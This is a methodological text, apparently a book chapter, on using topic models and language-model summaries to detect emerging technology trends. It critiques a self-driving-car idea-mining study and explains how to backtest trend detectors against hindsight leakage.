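An analyst could truthfully report that safety research has more than doubled, that its share of the corpus is falling, or that simulation is spreading through safety research. A firm that wants to hire safety engineers needs the count, while a funder who worries that safety isn't keeping pace needs the share. A company selling simulators needs the probability of the word "simulation" within the safety topic, which has tripled even as the topic's share has shrunk.

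Shares always add up to 100%, so a topic can lose share even if its paper count stays the same. If 400 of the new papers were about cameras and lidar, the safety topic would have had to grow very fast to stay at 20%. It helps to show the count beside the share on every chart.

"Share" has more than one definition. Savin and colleagues average the topic mixtures of a year's documents, so the shares add up to 100%. Mühlroth and Grottke calculate the fraction of documents in which a topic reaches a weight of 0.1. In the toy corpus, the two headlines from 2016 have sensing weights of 0.80 and 0.10 and liability weights of 0.20 and 0.90. Averaging gives sensing a share of 45% and liability 55%. The threshold method gives both topics a share of 100%, because each reaches 0.1 in both headlines. Both methods are valid, but an analyst can't compare a curve from one with a curve from the other.

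### Putting a band on the curve

A curve without a margin of error invites people to explain its every movement. If each paper either is or isn't about safety, an approximate 95% band for a share *p* among *n* papers is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives 20% ± 5.5 points in the first year and 15% ± 2.9 points in the last. The margin on the difference is 6.2 points, so the apparent fall of 5 points is compatible with anything from a fall of 11 to a rise of 1. The evidence that safety's share is falling is therefore weak. The evidence that the count grew is much stronger, with an increase by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.3.

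For topic mixtures or word probabilities, resampling is easier than using a formula. The analyst draws 600 papers at random from the year's 600, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. After a thousand such draws, the band is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The analyst should draw whole papers, because the words within a paper aren't independent. If several papers come from one project, drawing whole projects is better.

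Resampling a single fit leaves out the variation between fits. If the share in the final year ranges from 12% to 19% across the 30 refits of the stability check, the band of 12% to 18% from one fit is too narrow, and the analyst should resample within every fit and pool the results.

Resampling also fails when a topic has no documents in a slice, because every draw gives zero and the band has no width. A rule of thumb for the upper limit is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of documents in the slice. If none of 200 papers covers the topic, its true share could still be as high as 1.5%, which is enough for a weak signal.

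### Other reasons for a rising curve

Even a rise well outside its band may have nothing to do with the technology. The usual other causes show different signs, and each is fairly easy to check for.

| Cause | Usual appearance | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A new journal enters the corpus | A step up that lasts | Redraw the curve using only sources present throughout |
| A concept gets a new name | One topic rises as another falls | Add the two curves together, and read documents from both |
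| One event | A spike that fades | Remove the texts that mention the event and redraw |
| An incomplete last slice | A jump or drop at the final point only | Compare the same months of earlier years, or drop the point |
| Smoothing | A rise that begins before its cause | Plot the unsmoothed values |
| The topic changes subject | A steady curve with new top words | Read the earliest and latest documents side by side |

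Suppose that 45 of the 90 safety papers come from a journal that wasn't in the database in the first year. Without it, the count rises only from 40 to 45 and the share falls to 8%. The growth may still be real if the journal is new, rather than an old one the database has added, because a publisher may have launched it in response to interest.

Incomplete slices can raise a topic's share as well as lower it. If an analyst collects papers in April, the slice for that year may contain 150 papers, 45 of them from a safety workshop in January. The safety topic's share then appears to have doubled to 30%. Publication delay, which the chapter on building the corpus covers, has similar effects over a longer period.

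*Narrative Shift Detection* (Lange, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses a helpful method for identifying the event behind a change in a topic. It compares the topic's word counts in one month with those of up to four months before, then leaves out one word at a time to see which omission makes the periods most alike. In October 2014, the words behind a change in the *Wall Street Journal*'s healthcare topic were "ebola, drug, africa, worker, dallas". In a topic on self-driving cars, a street name and a driver's surname at the top of such a list would point to a single crash.

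Savin and colleagues smooth their curves by averaging each year with the two years before it and the two after. If a topic jumped from nothing to 5% in 2010 and stayed there, and each year had the same number of patents, the smoothed curve would show 1% in 2008 and 2% in 2009. The averaging makes 380 small curves readable, but it also makes them unsuitable for dating the start of a trend.

They also classify the curves by rule, counting a topic as rising if its net change exceeds 0.3 times its total movement up and down. A share that goes 2%, 4%, 3%, 5% has a net change of 3 points and a total movement of 5, a ratio of 0.6, so it is rising. A share that goes 2%, 5%, 1%, 3% has a ratio of 0.11, so it doesn't count as rising. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a smooth climb from 0.10% to 0.12% also qualifies.

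### Matching topics to outside texts

Savin and colleagues fitted LDA to 22,927 US robot patents granted between 1977 and 2017, and wanted to know which of the 380 topics concerned service robots, meaning those that work outside industrial automation. Naming the topics by hand is slow, and they wanted to avoid relying on experts' judgement, so they used an industry body's descriptions of 49 kinds of service robot, from milking machines to surgical systems, as reference texts.

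Their software looks for words that a topic shares with a description. A shared word gets more weight if it is relevant to the topic and if the description uses it repeatedly. It gets less weight if it is common in general English, and each additional description that contains it cuts its weight to a quarter. The matching score is the sum of the weights of all shared words. They chose the cut-off score that gave the largest number of topics exactly one match.

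This matched 21 of the 380 topics. Eight of them (38%) were rising, compared with 17% of all topics. Medicine and logistics stood out both in the patents and in sales of service robots. The sales figures are useful support because they don't depend on vocabulary.

Some of the matches are plainly wrong. In a second model with 190 topics, a topic with the words "steer", "lane", "car", "road" and "driverless" matched "Agriculture", perhaps because the description of farm robots mentions steering, although the list of service robots includes "Personal transportation". Another topic, with "roof", "automobile" and "fender", matched heavy construction. Savin and colleagues consider the 380-topic model more accurate, but in that model a topic with many terms from remote surgery had no match, even though it often appeared in the same patents as the main surgery topic.

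Reading a few patents from each matched topic would have caught the driverless farm. Matching is useful for suggesting names and making two studies comparable, as long as a person checks the result. It helps less with weak signals, because a new subject may not have a reference text yet.

### Language-model summaries of change

Boutaleb and colleagues use GPT-4o to explain BERTrend's signals by turning each topic's documents into readable prose. For each date, the model writes a title, the main developments and a short analysis. For every date after the first, it also describes what is new. They then use a second prompt to generate, from this summary, possible effects, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, links with other trends, and factors that might speed up or slow the development.

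Their example is bluetongue, a viral disease of ruminants, which appeared in France in a new form in July 2024. They sensibly chose an event that came after the model's training data, so the outcome could not have been in that data. But one example shows only that the method can produce a plausible account, and they don't report how many of the account's statements were correct.

The template also has no option for reporting "nothing new", and the second prompt includes only the summary. An error in the first step can therefore become a scenario in the second, where nobody can trace it to the original article.

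Lange and colleagues measured what can go wrong in interpreting topic changes, using 68 changes that their topic model found in 795,800 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2009 to 2023. For each change, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, the topic's old and new top words and the five articles that made most use of the words behind the change. They asked it to decide whether journalists were telling a different story or only the events had changed.

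Three experts found a shift in the story in 37 of 68 cases, while the language model reported one in 60. Its accuracy was 57%, hardly better than the 54% it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. The published figures imply that it reported a shift in 26 of the 31 cases where the experts saw none. It correctly explained 31 of the 37 shifts that the experts found. A larger model would probably do better, but part of the fault may lie in the prompt, which asked the leading question of how the story had shifted before asking whether it had.

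Other tests suggest where to look for errors:

- **Direction.** *ChartInsighter* (2025) examined 199 false statements in language-model summaries of time-series charts. In 22% of them, the model got the direction of a trend wrong. This is a share of the errors, not of all statements, but it is a good reason to calculate every figure in ordinary software and paste it in.
- **Endings.** *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that long summaries tended to be least faithful to their sources near the end. BERTrend's template puts the passage on what is new last.
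- **Method.** *NTS-CoT* (2026) compared two ways of producing news timelines with language models. For 217 pairs of entries, people judged one method's entry more faithful 68% of the time. The preference doesn't show how often either was wrong, and the paper notes that such errors have had little study.

A harder problem is that a summary can be faithful to its texts and still hide a poor cluster. One topic in the 190-topic robot model combines "ophthalmic_lens" and "hydration" with "perimeter", "cliff" and "lawn". It seems to mix documents about making contact lenses with documents about robot mower sensors. A language model could easily summarise it as "advances in optical technology for robotics", which sounds like a trend and is consistent with every document in the cluster.

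*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) flags a cluster as incoherent when its typical texts don't support the summary. This catches invented content, but a sufficiently vague summary would pass. The check in *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026) is probably better for this purpose. Before any summary is written, a language model labels five of the cluster's texts separately, and the cluster fails if the labels differ. For the robot topic, labels such as "contact lenses" and "lawn mowers" would show that the cluster is incoherent.

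An intruder test works on texts as well as on words. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another. GPT-4.1 found the odd one out in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on how the sentences were chosen, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the failures were GPT-4.1's mistakes. In another, the cluster combined sentences that expressed opposite opinions on the same subject. In a study of whether people trust robotaxis, a cluster like that would not separate trust from distrust.

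A summary that passes these checks should still cite a document for each statement, so that the analyst can open it.

### What experts and roadmaps add

Mühlroth and Grottke acknowledge that their model can't explain why a topic grows, and they leave that to a firm's experts. The reason matters because a technology's curve can rise even when the technology is about to be replaced. As they point out, a new technology may increase the use of the old one before replacing it. If the numbers of papers on lidar and on cameras are both rising, the curves can't show whether carmakers will keep using both or drop lidar within a few years.

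To help the experts decide what to read, Mühlroth and Grottke plot each topic by novelty and growth and attach a suggested action to each quadrant. In research papers from 2014, blockchain fell in the "evaluate" quadrant. In patents from 2015, its growth was −0.0019, just below zero, and the suggestion changed to monitoring and exploring it. An uncertainty band would show when a topic is too close to a quadrant boundary for its placement to be reliable.

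Experts can also filter a computer-ranked list before it reaches policymakers, as people did with the JRC's list. The panel should get the documents and the banded curve along with the topic's name. It also helps if each member writes down a judgement before the discussion, for the same reason the second namer works blind.

A common way to record what the panel decides is a technology roadmap, a chart with time along one axis and layers for research, products and markets, joined by links showing what depends on what. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Topic analysis and forecasting for science, technology and innovation*, built one for big data research. They grouped terms from the US National Science Foundation's computing awards into topics and traced how the topics interacted over time. The roadmap combined this history with experts' forecasts. The study was a demonstration by researchers,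 not the foundation's own plan, and awards show what a funder has already chosen to support.

Once a forecast is on a chart, readers may not be able to tell which parts came from the texts. Separate columns prevent this. For an insurer, two of the invented topics from the stability check might become:

| Topic | Evidence from the texts | Panel's judgement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
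| Remote operators | Share up by 1.1 to 1.9 points; rising in all 27 fits that contain it | Firms will want cover for operators' mistakes within three years | A regulator forbids remote driving |
| Cleaning of shared cars | Present in only 6 of 30 fits; a dozen documents | Too early to act; read new documents every quarter | A first lawsuit over an infection |

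## A worked case: research on self-driving cars

*Eliciting Evolving Topics, Trends and Foresight about Self-driving Cars* (Ayele and Juell-Skielse, 2020) applied the 2006 dynamic topic model to academic papers. The aim was to find trends that would suggest research agendas and product ideas to universities, carmakers and organisations that support innovation. *Adapting CRISP-DM for Idea Mining* (Ayele, 2020) turned the study's steps into a reusable procedure based on CRISP-DM, a widely used standard for data-mining projects.

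| Phase of the procedure | What they did for self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Technology need assessment | Set four goals, such as identifying emerging trends |
| Data collection and understanding | Downloaded 5,425 records from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and removed duplicates |
| Data preparation | Removed uninformative words such as "IEEE" and "copyright", lemmatised the rest, joined word pairs and filtered terms by frequency |
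| Modelling for idea extraction | Fitted the dynamic model to ten yearly slices with Gensim, a free software library |
| Evaluation and idea extraction | Compared numbers of topics by coherence, named the topics, charted their words, and ran correlations and regressions |
| Reporting innovative ideas | Wrote up the trends, research agendas and ideas |

The order of the phases is sensible, and analysts can return to an earlier phase when the data or topics turn out to be poor. The goals are the weakest part of the plan, because almost any set of plausible trends would have met them. They include no decision that the results might change and no measure of success, although the procedure requires one.

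### The records and the missing words

Two searches for the same subject can return very different collections. In *Mind the Gap*, Mora, Wu and Panori (2020) searched Scopus in January 2020 for nine phrases, combining "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving" with "car", "vehicle" and "automobile". They found 18,153 publications from 1970 to 2019. About 14,500 were from the last ten of those years, nearly three times as many as Ayele and Juell-Skielse collected for a ten-year period. The two periods may not match exactly, and the larger collection isn't necessarily better, since it includes many papers about submarines and farm machinery.

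The frequency filter matters more for weak signals. Ayele describes keeping terms found in "more than 100 documents or less than 95% of the documents". Read literally, this rule removes nothing, because any term too rare to meet the first condition meets the second. Gensim's standard filter applies both limits, so Ayele probably meant "and".

If so, the filter removed every term found in 100 records or fewer, or about 1.8% of the collection. Suppose "teleoperation" had appeared in 4, 8, 16 and 32 abstracts in the last four years. The filter would have deleted it even though its use doubled every year, because the total is only 60. The term would have passed after one more doubling, but by then 64 papers a year would have been using it, and an attentive engineer would probably have noticed it without a topic model.

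Ayele used the filter to keep the vocabulary manageable and the topics easy to interpret. Those are good reasons for summarising a field, but they don't suit a study that is also presented as foresight.

The floor also applies to all ten years together, so which words are kept depends largely on the years with the most papers. In the search by Mora and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the last decade's papers came from 2017 to 2019. If the 5,425 records were spread in the same way, only about 1,700 of them would come from the first seven years. A subject that flourished briefly in those years could easily be missing from the vocabulary, and the early parts of the curves would be based on few documents.

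### What the rising words mean

Ayele and Juell-Skielse fitted models with several numbers of topics and kept the one with the highest coherence. Coherence is a reasonable way to narrow the options, but other researchers have found that it can favour broad topics and doesn't reliably match human judgement. The procedure doesn't include refitting the model with other random seeds, so it can't show which topics would reappear in a second run.

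It also does not report the drift variance, which controls how fast a topic's words can change. Gensim's default is 0.005. Under that setting, the typical change built into the model's prior is only about 24% over nine yearly steps, measured as a word's probability relative to the other words. Plenty of data can outweigh this prior, but a word that has only just passed the 100-document floor provides little. Some of the gradual slopes in the charts may therefore come from the setting.

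People then worked out what the abbreviations stood for and named each topic based on its words. Two specialists at RISE, a Swedish research institute, helped interpret the results, which was sensible because "control" or "navigation" can mean different things to an engineer and a computer scientist.

In one topic, "smart" became more probable alongside words such as "road", "traffic" and "communication". Ayele takes this as a sign of growing academic interest in smart cities. In another, "pedestrian", "collision", "accident" and "break" (presumably "brake") became more probable, as did "safety". Ayele concludes that demand for control and safety is increasing.

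The charts don't fully support either reading. A word can become more probable within a topic while the topic itself shrinks, so showing that interest in safety grew also requires checking topic shares and document counts. The texts are also academic papers, so they reflect what researchers publish. Researchers may be responding to public demand, but they may equally be responding to a funding call or a new set of pedestrian images that makes experiments easier.

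The word "smart" has another problem, which Ayele and Juell-Skielse partly acknowledge by calling it a buzzword. Engineers wrote about "intelligent" transport long before "smart" became fashionable. If "intelligent" fell as "smart" rose, the chart shows a change of name. Plotting the two words together would check this in a few minutes.

The full list of trends includes safety, trust, traffic, parking, roads, power use, steering, machine learning, lidar, real-time 3D image processing, navigation and design for disabled people. It covers so much of what a self-driving car has to do that a manufacturer would struggle to choose a project from it. A ranking by size and speed of growth, with falling words listed beside rising ones, would have been more useful. Some words must have become less probable, because the word probabilities within each topic add up to one.

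### Why lidar and radar rise together

Ayele also looks for product ideas in pairs of words whose probabilities move together. Two scatterplots illustrate this, one for "lidar" and "radar" and one for "lidar" and "cloud". The idea comes from a story about an analyst at a digital photography company who noticed an association between "digital photography" and "mobile phone", ignored it, and so missed the camera phone. However, the same analyst must have seen many other associations that led nowhere.

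The examples are less promising than the camera phone. Cars often carry both lidar and radar, so engineers already know the two are used together. "Cloud" could refer to cloud computing, but next to "lidar" it more likely comes from "point cloud", the usual name for the set of points that a lidar measures. In that case the association only reflects the usual vocabulary of lidar research.

A bigger problem is that any two words whose use rises steadily will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The invented figures below show the uses per 1,000 words of "radar" in a sensing topic and "insurer" in a liability topic.

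| Year | "Radar" | Change | "Insurer" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | n/a | 20 | n/a |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 23 | +3 |
| 3 | 16 | +4 | 26 | +3 |
| 4 | 18 | +2 | 27 | +1 |
| 5 | 22 | +4 | 28 | +1 |
| 6 | 25 | +3 | 30 | +2 |
| 7 | 27 | +2 | 33 | +3 |
| 8 | 31 | +4 | 36 | +3 |
| 9 | 33 | +2 | 37 | +1 |
| 10 | 37 | +4 | 38 | +1 |

"Radar" and "insurer" have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but only because both trend upward. Their yearly changes, which statisticians call first differences, have a correlation of exactly zero. In the years when "radar" rose fastest, "insurer" gained 2 on average, the same as in the other years.

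Ayele recommends testing correlations for statistical significance, but the usual test doesn't help here because it assumes independent points. Yearly values of a drifting word aren't independent, since each one starts from the last. With ten independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Two unrelated random walks typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, so they pass the test far more often than one time in twenty.

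Smoothing makes false matches more likely because it turns erratic counts into steady slopes. An analyst should therefore calculate the differences from the raw yearly frequencies rather than the model's output, in which smoothing spreads one year's jump into the neighbouring years. Even then, the analyst has only nine differences to compare, which is very few.

Words from the same topic also move together because the model groups words partly by whether they occur in the same documents. If a topic drifts towards sensors, most of its sensor words will rise at once. A better way to find out whether engineers are combining lidar with radar in new ways would be to count the abstracts that mention both, compare that count with the number expected by chance, and read some of those abstracts.

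### Forecasting from ten points

The last statistical step extends a word's curve into the future. Ayele cites advice that simple regression needs at least four observations and that ARIMA, a more elaborate forecasting method, needs at least 50. Ayele has ten yearly values and therefore uses simple regression. Ayele was right to avoid ARIMA, but simple regression is still a crude way to forecast.

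A straight line fitted to the invented "radar" figures rises by 3 a year and predicts 51.6 uses per 1,000 words in year 15. The standard formula gives a 95% range of 1.9 either side, but it assumes that use of the word returns to the same line after every deviation. If use instead changes by a random step each year, rising by 3 on average, the prediction is almost the same, at 52, but the range widens to 6.4 either side. The dynamic topic model also assumes random steps, so the wider range is more consistent with how the analyst obtained the curve.

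Ayele suggests judging such forecasts by their p-values and residual standard error, a measure of how far the points lie from the line. A smoothed curve will usually do well on both, because smoothing has already removed most of the scatter. Both measure how well the line fits the last ten years, and ten points can't show whether a steady rise is about to level off. A line fitted to a declining word will predict a negative probability if the analyst extends it far enough.

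A foresight analyst could reasonably say that "radar" has been rising and may keep rising for a year or two. The data can't support the precision of a numerical forecast five years ahead.

Ayele left an empirical evaluation of the procedure to later work. The self-driving study can't serve as that evaluation, because Ayele derived the procedure from it and then used it to demonstrate the procedure. Ayele's doctoral thesis, *A toolbox for idea generation and evaluation* (2022), again presents the study as a demonstration. In a more informative test, a different team would follow the six phases for another technology, and a firm's engineers would then compare the resulting ideas with their own without knowing which were which.

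### Other maps of the same research

Other studies of self-driving research offer a partial check on the trends. Ayele and Juell-Skielse had already fitted a static LDA model in 2018, which Stockholm University's page *Workneh Yilma Ayele* summarises. *Understanding the long-term emergence of autonomous vehicles technologies* (Seokkun, Youtie and colleagues, 2021) used an indicator to pick out emerging terms in publication records. *Discovering latent topics and trends in autonomous vehicle-related research* (Tamakloe and Park, 2023) fitted a structural topic model to transport journals. *The Road to Autonomy* (Domenteanu, Diaconu and colleagues, 2025) applied both LDA and BERTopic to papers on artificial intelligence in autonomous vehicles.

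| Study | Texts | Period | Themes or trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model of 2018 | More than 2,700 | No trends over time | Urban planning, interaction between driver and car, control, ethics, safety and risk, machine learning |
| Ayele and Juell-Skielse | 5,425 records | Ten years | Safety, trust, traffic, lidar, navigation and many others rising |
| Mora and colleagues | 6,970 papers linked by citations | 1970–2019 | Thirteen clusters, most of them technical |
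| Seokkun and colleagues | Publication records | 1991–2018 | Path planning, then urban driving and communication, then machine learning and object detection |
| Tamakloe and Park | 3,292 abstracts | 2016–2022 | User perceptions and vehicle control common; safety and environment emerging from late 2021 |
| Domenteanu and colleagues | 2,228 articles | 1995–2024 | Object detection, driving models, control, safety, cybersecurity |

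The studies seem to disagree about safety. Safety was already a rising term in the 2020 study, but Tamakloe and Park found it among the least common themes and date its emergence to late 2021. Both findings could be right, because the 2020 study covers words within topics in a wide range of publications, while Tamakloe and Park cover whole themes in transport journals, where a paper on detecting pedestrians might count as object detection. An insurer who read only one of the studies could be wrong by several years about when safety research began to grow quickly.

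The findings are more consistent for research on people. Mora and colleagues found one cluster on social effects and public acceptance and another on ethics and how people interact with the cars. About 71% of the papers in each cluster date from 2017 to 2019, compared with 55% of all the papers in their search. This fits the rise of "trust" in the 2020 study. Mora and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis by Gandia and colleagues, in which the social sciences began to contribute more from around 2015. The three studies probably analysed many of the same papers, so their results are not fully independent.

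Two studies also found traces of the driverless-car races run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seokkun and colleagues link the races to the topics that emerged in the second decade of their data, and Mora and colleagues named a cluster after the 2007 race. A prize competition can evidently shape a research field for years, but a model fitted to the texts alone would show this influence only as a growing topic.

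Mora and colleagues grouped papers by citation before analysing their text. They kept only papers that cited or were cited by others in the collection, which removed 62% of the original 18,153. An algorithm then divided the rest into 13 clusters, and the researchers ran a topic model within each. Four outside experts agreed with the overall structure and suggested only small changes.

The method creates a false decline. All 13 clusters had fewer papers in 2019 than in 2018, although total publications peaked in 2019. This is probably because recent papers had not yet had time to attract citations, so more of them were excluded. An analyst who plotted the clusters without knowing this would conclude that every part of the field was shrinking. The requirement for citation links also tends to exclude weak signals, since an isolated paper on an unfamiliar subject is especially likely to have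 none.

The search terms also produced three clusters that deal mainly with farm machinery, underwater vehicles and warehouse storage systems. These are real research themes, but a carmaker would want to remove them before calculating any shares. The number of clusters means little in itself. A separate study by Rashidi and colleagues, which Mora and colleagues describe, also found thirteen themes, but several of its labels are as general as "Algorithm" and "Controller".

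The 2018 static model had ethics and urban planning among its topics, while the main research areas of the 2020 study include computer vision, sensors and navigation. Because the collection nearly doubled and the model changed, this difference is only weak evidence that the field shifted from social questions to engineering.

In the most recent map of the literature, Domenteanu and colleagues counted 45 articles in 2018 and 612 in 2024. LDA and BERTopic found largely the same core subjects. These included cybersecurity, which was not among the trends highlighted in the 2020 study. The researchers kept only items that their database classed as articles, which excluded 1,769 others. Computer scientists often present new work at conferences first, so new subjects probably appear later in this map than they would if it included conference papers.

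Path planning, the problem of choosing a route and a safe trajectory, shows how much a trend can depend on the method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Topic Analysis in Academic Journals using Convex Non-negative Matrix Factorization Method*, analysed the abstracts of one automation journal. In separate models for 2020, 2021 and 2022, path planning ranked 8th, 13th and 2nd among the topics. The apparent rise in 2022 is based on data that ended with the year's second issue.

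Yang and colleagues then combined the three years in two ways. Ordinary matrix factorisation ranked path planning 8th, and their refined version ranked it 3rd. The two versions of the topic shared 19 of their top 20 words, so only its rank differed. Yang and colleagues prefer the higher rank because it fits the topic's 2nd place in 2022, but they had no outside evidence of how important path planning was. Seokkun and colleagues had found it emerging as early as the 1990s. A manager could reasonably have concluded from the same abstracts that path planning was a leading, middling or old topic.

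### The trends and the robotaxis of 2026

In 2020, Mora and colleagues wrote that the commercial availability of self-driving vehicles was "still far from becoming a reality". By November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026). It had also paused driverless freeway rides across the United States. California had barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The trends in the 2020 study loosely fit these events, since safety, trust, roads and traffic all matter to a robotaxi service, but they would have fitted just as well if robotaxis had failed. Research on collisions could grow whether cars became safer or more dangerous, and Waymo's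 own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. A collection of abstracts might have shown growing research on construction zones or police directing traffic, if those terms met the 100-document minimum. It could not have shown how many people would pay for rides or when a regulator would intervene. An analyst would need company reports, regulatory records and news for that. Anyone who searched the old abstracts for "construction zone" today would also be choosing the term with knowledge of the freeway incident.

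## Testing whether the signals predict anything

A flag on a topic such as remote operators can stand for three different predictions. Each of them needs its own kind of evidence.

| Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The topic will grow in the corpus | Later counts or shares from the same sources |
| A new topic will form | A later clustering, and people who confirm that its documents share a new subject |
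| The technology will matter in the world | Sales, adoption, hiring or other records from outside the corpus |

Success at predicting one outcome doesn't imply success at predicting another. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) scored a detector of growing biomedical topics and had to count COVID-19 as one of its failures because papers about the disease later declined, even though the topic was clearly important.

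### Running a backtest

A backtest repeats the analyst's work as it would have been at a past date. For self-driving cars it might go like this:

1. **Freeze.** Choose a date, say the end of 2018, and discard every text and correction that arrived later.
2. **Refit.** Build the vocabulary and topics again, and set all thresholds again, from what is left.
3. **Record.** List a fixed number of flags, such as 20, and write down the rule that will decide which were right.
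4. **Score.** Assign the texts of the next three years to the frozen topics and apply the rule. Refitting on all the years would redraw the very topics under test.
5. **Compare.** Score some simple rivals on the same topics, such as a random draw and the rule "last year's growth continues".

Precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall is the share of successes that were flagged. Suppose the frozen model has 400 topics and 30 of them later triple.

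| List of 20 flags | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, on average | 1.5 | 7.5% | 5% |
| Fastest growth last year | 5 | 25% | 17% |
| The detector | 6 | 30% | 20% |
| A perfect list | 20 | 100% | 67% |

The detector is four times better than chance, but it got only one more hit than a simple rule that anyone could apply in a spreadsheet. With 20 flags, the 95% range for its precision is about 15% to 52%, so one extra hit doesn't show that the detector is better than the rule.

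Repeating the test at several dates gives more flags to count, but some may be for the same topic in different years. In Gracia's test, 85 successful flags covered only 63 different names.

### How later knowledge leaks in

A hindsight leak occurs when information from after the cutoff date reaches the flags. Smoothing is a common cause. The backward pass of the 2006 model leaks this way, and so does a centred moving average, which *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models in finance, lists as a source of the same error. The survey also warns against shuffled cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the documents into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. If the parts mix dates, a model can train on May's articles before being tested on March's.

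Embedding models also leak information from after the cutoff, but less visibly. A model trained in 2024 has probably seen many texts that use "remote operator" and "teleoperation" together, so it may place two stray documents from 2015 close together when a model from 2015 would have kept them apart. The backtest then finds a cluster that no analyst could have found at the time. Using a model trained only on texts from before the cutoff avoids this problem. *NoLBERT* (2025), for example, introduces a language model trained only on texts from 1976 to 1995.

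The size of this leak is uncertain, and the measurements come from finance. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that trading on one model's reading of news headlines returned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with versions trained before each year's headlines, and 33.0 with the latest version. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest effect when predicting next-day share returns. Neither result shows how much a topic model gains over several years, so an analyst should run the backtest with both an old and a new embedding model and compare the flags.

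Databases change too. Gracia found that MeSH, the subject vocabulary for the PubMed database of biomedical papers, has a term created in 2019 that is attached to articles from 2006. Anyone who dates a subject by its first tagged article could be wrong by more than a decade.

Developers can also let later data influence their design choices. While revising the detector, Gracia found that one validation had used data up to 2025 for every cutoff, so its assessment of 2021 topics reflected the later decline in COVID-19 research. Without the later data, the revised detector did far worse than the version it was meant to improve. In an earlier trial, picking the best combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 successes, while the same procedure without seeing the scores gave 82.

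The last leak comes from choosing examples after they have succeeded. BERTrend's retrospective examples have this problem, as does any benchmark built backwards from topics that matured, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, because it can't show how many topics that began similarly never matured. In Gracia's example, the detector dates the rise of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, to July 2011, 29 months before American regulators approved it. But Gracia acknowledges that the case was chosen because it was famous, and that the lead shrinks to as little as seven months under other reasonable ways of dating the rise.

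### Forecasts of topic growth

Gracia's comparison of simple rules is probably the most useful published benchmark for a growth detector. Each rule picked 20 biomedical topics a year from 2017 to 2022, 120 in total. A pick succeeded if the topic's yearly paper count tripled within three years and reached 100. It failed if the count fell by 30% or more.

| Rule | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
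| Random draw from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Picking the fastest-growing topics found about twelve times as many successes as picking at random. It also found more than four times as many failures, probably because much rapid growth is a brief spike or a chance fluctuation in small counts. The rule selected two topics that shrank for every one that tripled. Burst detection, which looks for a sudden switch to a higher rate of publication, did much better, and a foresight team should check that a new detector outperforms it.

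Gracia's own detector had 85 successes and 3 failures. It first narrows the field to a set of candidates, then ranks them. A random draw from those candidates would already have had 26.7 successes and 15.1 failures, so the ranking multiplies the success rate by about three, and the narrowing accounts for the rest of the result. Nobody outside Gracia's company can check how either step works, because the company keeps the method secret. Gracia also developed the method already knowing the outcomes.

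For that reason, Gracia does not base any claim about future performance on the score of 85. Instead, the company has sealed six new lists of 20 topics by publishing timestamped digital fingerprints, which prove that the lists existed at that time without revealing their contents. Only two of the six lists come from the exact program that scored 85. The results are due in early 2029 and early 2030.

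The same paper has a rough comparison with human choices. For each of eight research funders, Gracia took the candidate topics named in the most grants, up to 20 a year. Between 21% and 36% of these topics succeeded, compared with 22% expected by chance. This is weak evidence that funders choose badly, because they don't choose grants to predict publication counts and the matching relied on exact names. But it does suggest that a topic's popularity with funders is a poor predictor of its growth.

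Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, ran a more open test on 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. They flagged a topic in 2022 if it was new, had recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, had appeared at three or more of the conferences, and had between 5 and 300 papers a year. A flag counted as correct if the topic's yearly paper count reached three times its 2022 level by 2025. They flagged 71 of the 223 topics, and 19 flags were correct. Precision was 27%, against a base rate of 13.5%, and recall was 63%.

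That is twice as good as chance, but the result has two weaknesses. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds on data up to 2021, but they chose the criteria after studying five famous successes, including a graphics technique that emerged only in 2024. The conferences also grew from 8,733 accepted papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share would have more than doubled its count. Federated learning, which counted as a false alarm, grew 2.5-fold, barely faster than the conferences as a whole. Scoring each topic's share of papers instead of its count would have corrected for this growth.

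To their credit, they name some of the misses, such as interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to qualify as new. They also published their flags for 2026 to 2028, including world models and AI agents, so anyone can check how accurate they turn out to be.

Predicting how much a topic's share will change is harder than predicting which topics will grow most. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how the shares of 202 AI topics would change from one twelve-month period to the next. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line gave an R² of 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average change for every topic. The best of their simple methods, which used the publication records of a topic's authors, reached 0.17. A method based on citations had the highest correlation with the real changes (0.61) but misjudged their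 size so badly that its R² was −2.37. An analyst might use it to rank topics, but not to estimate how much their shares will change.

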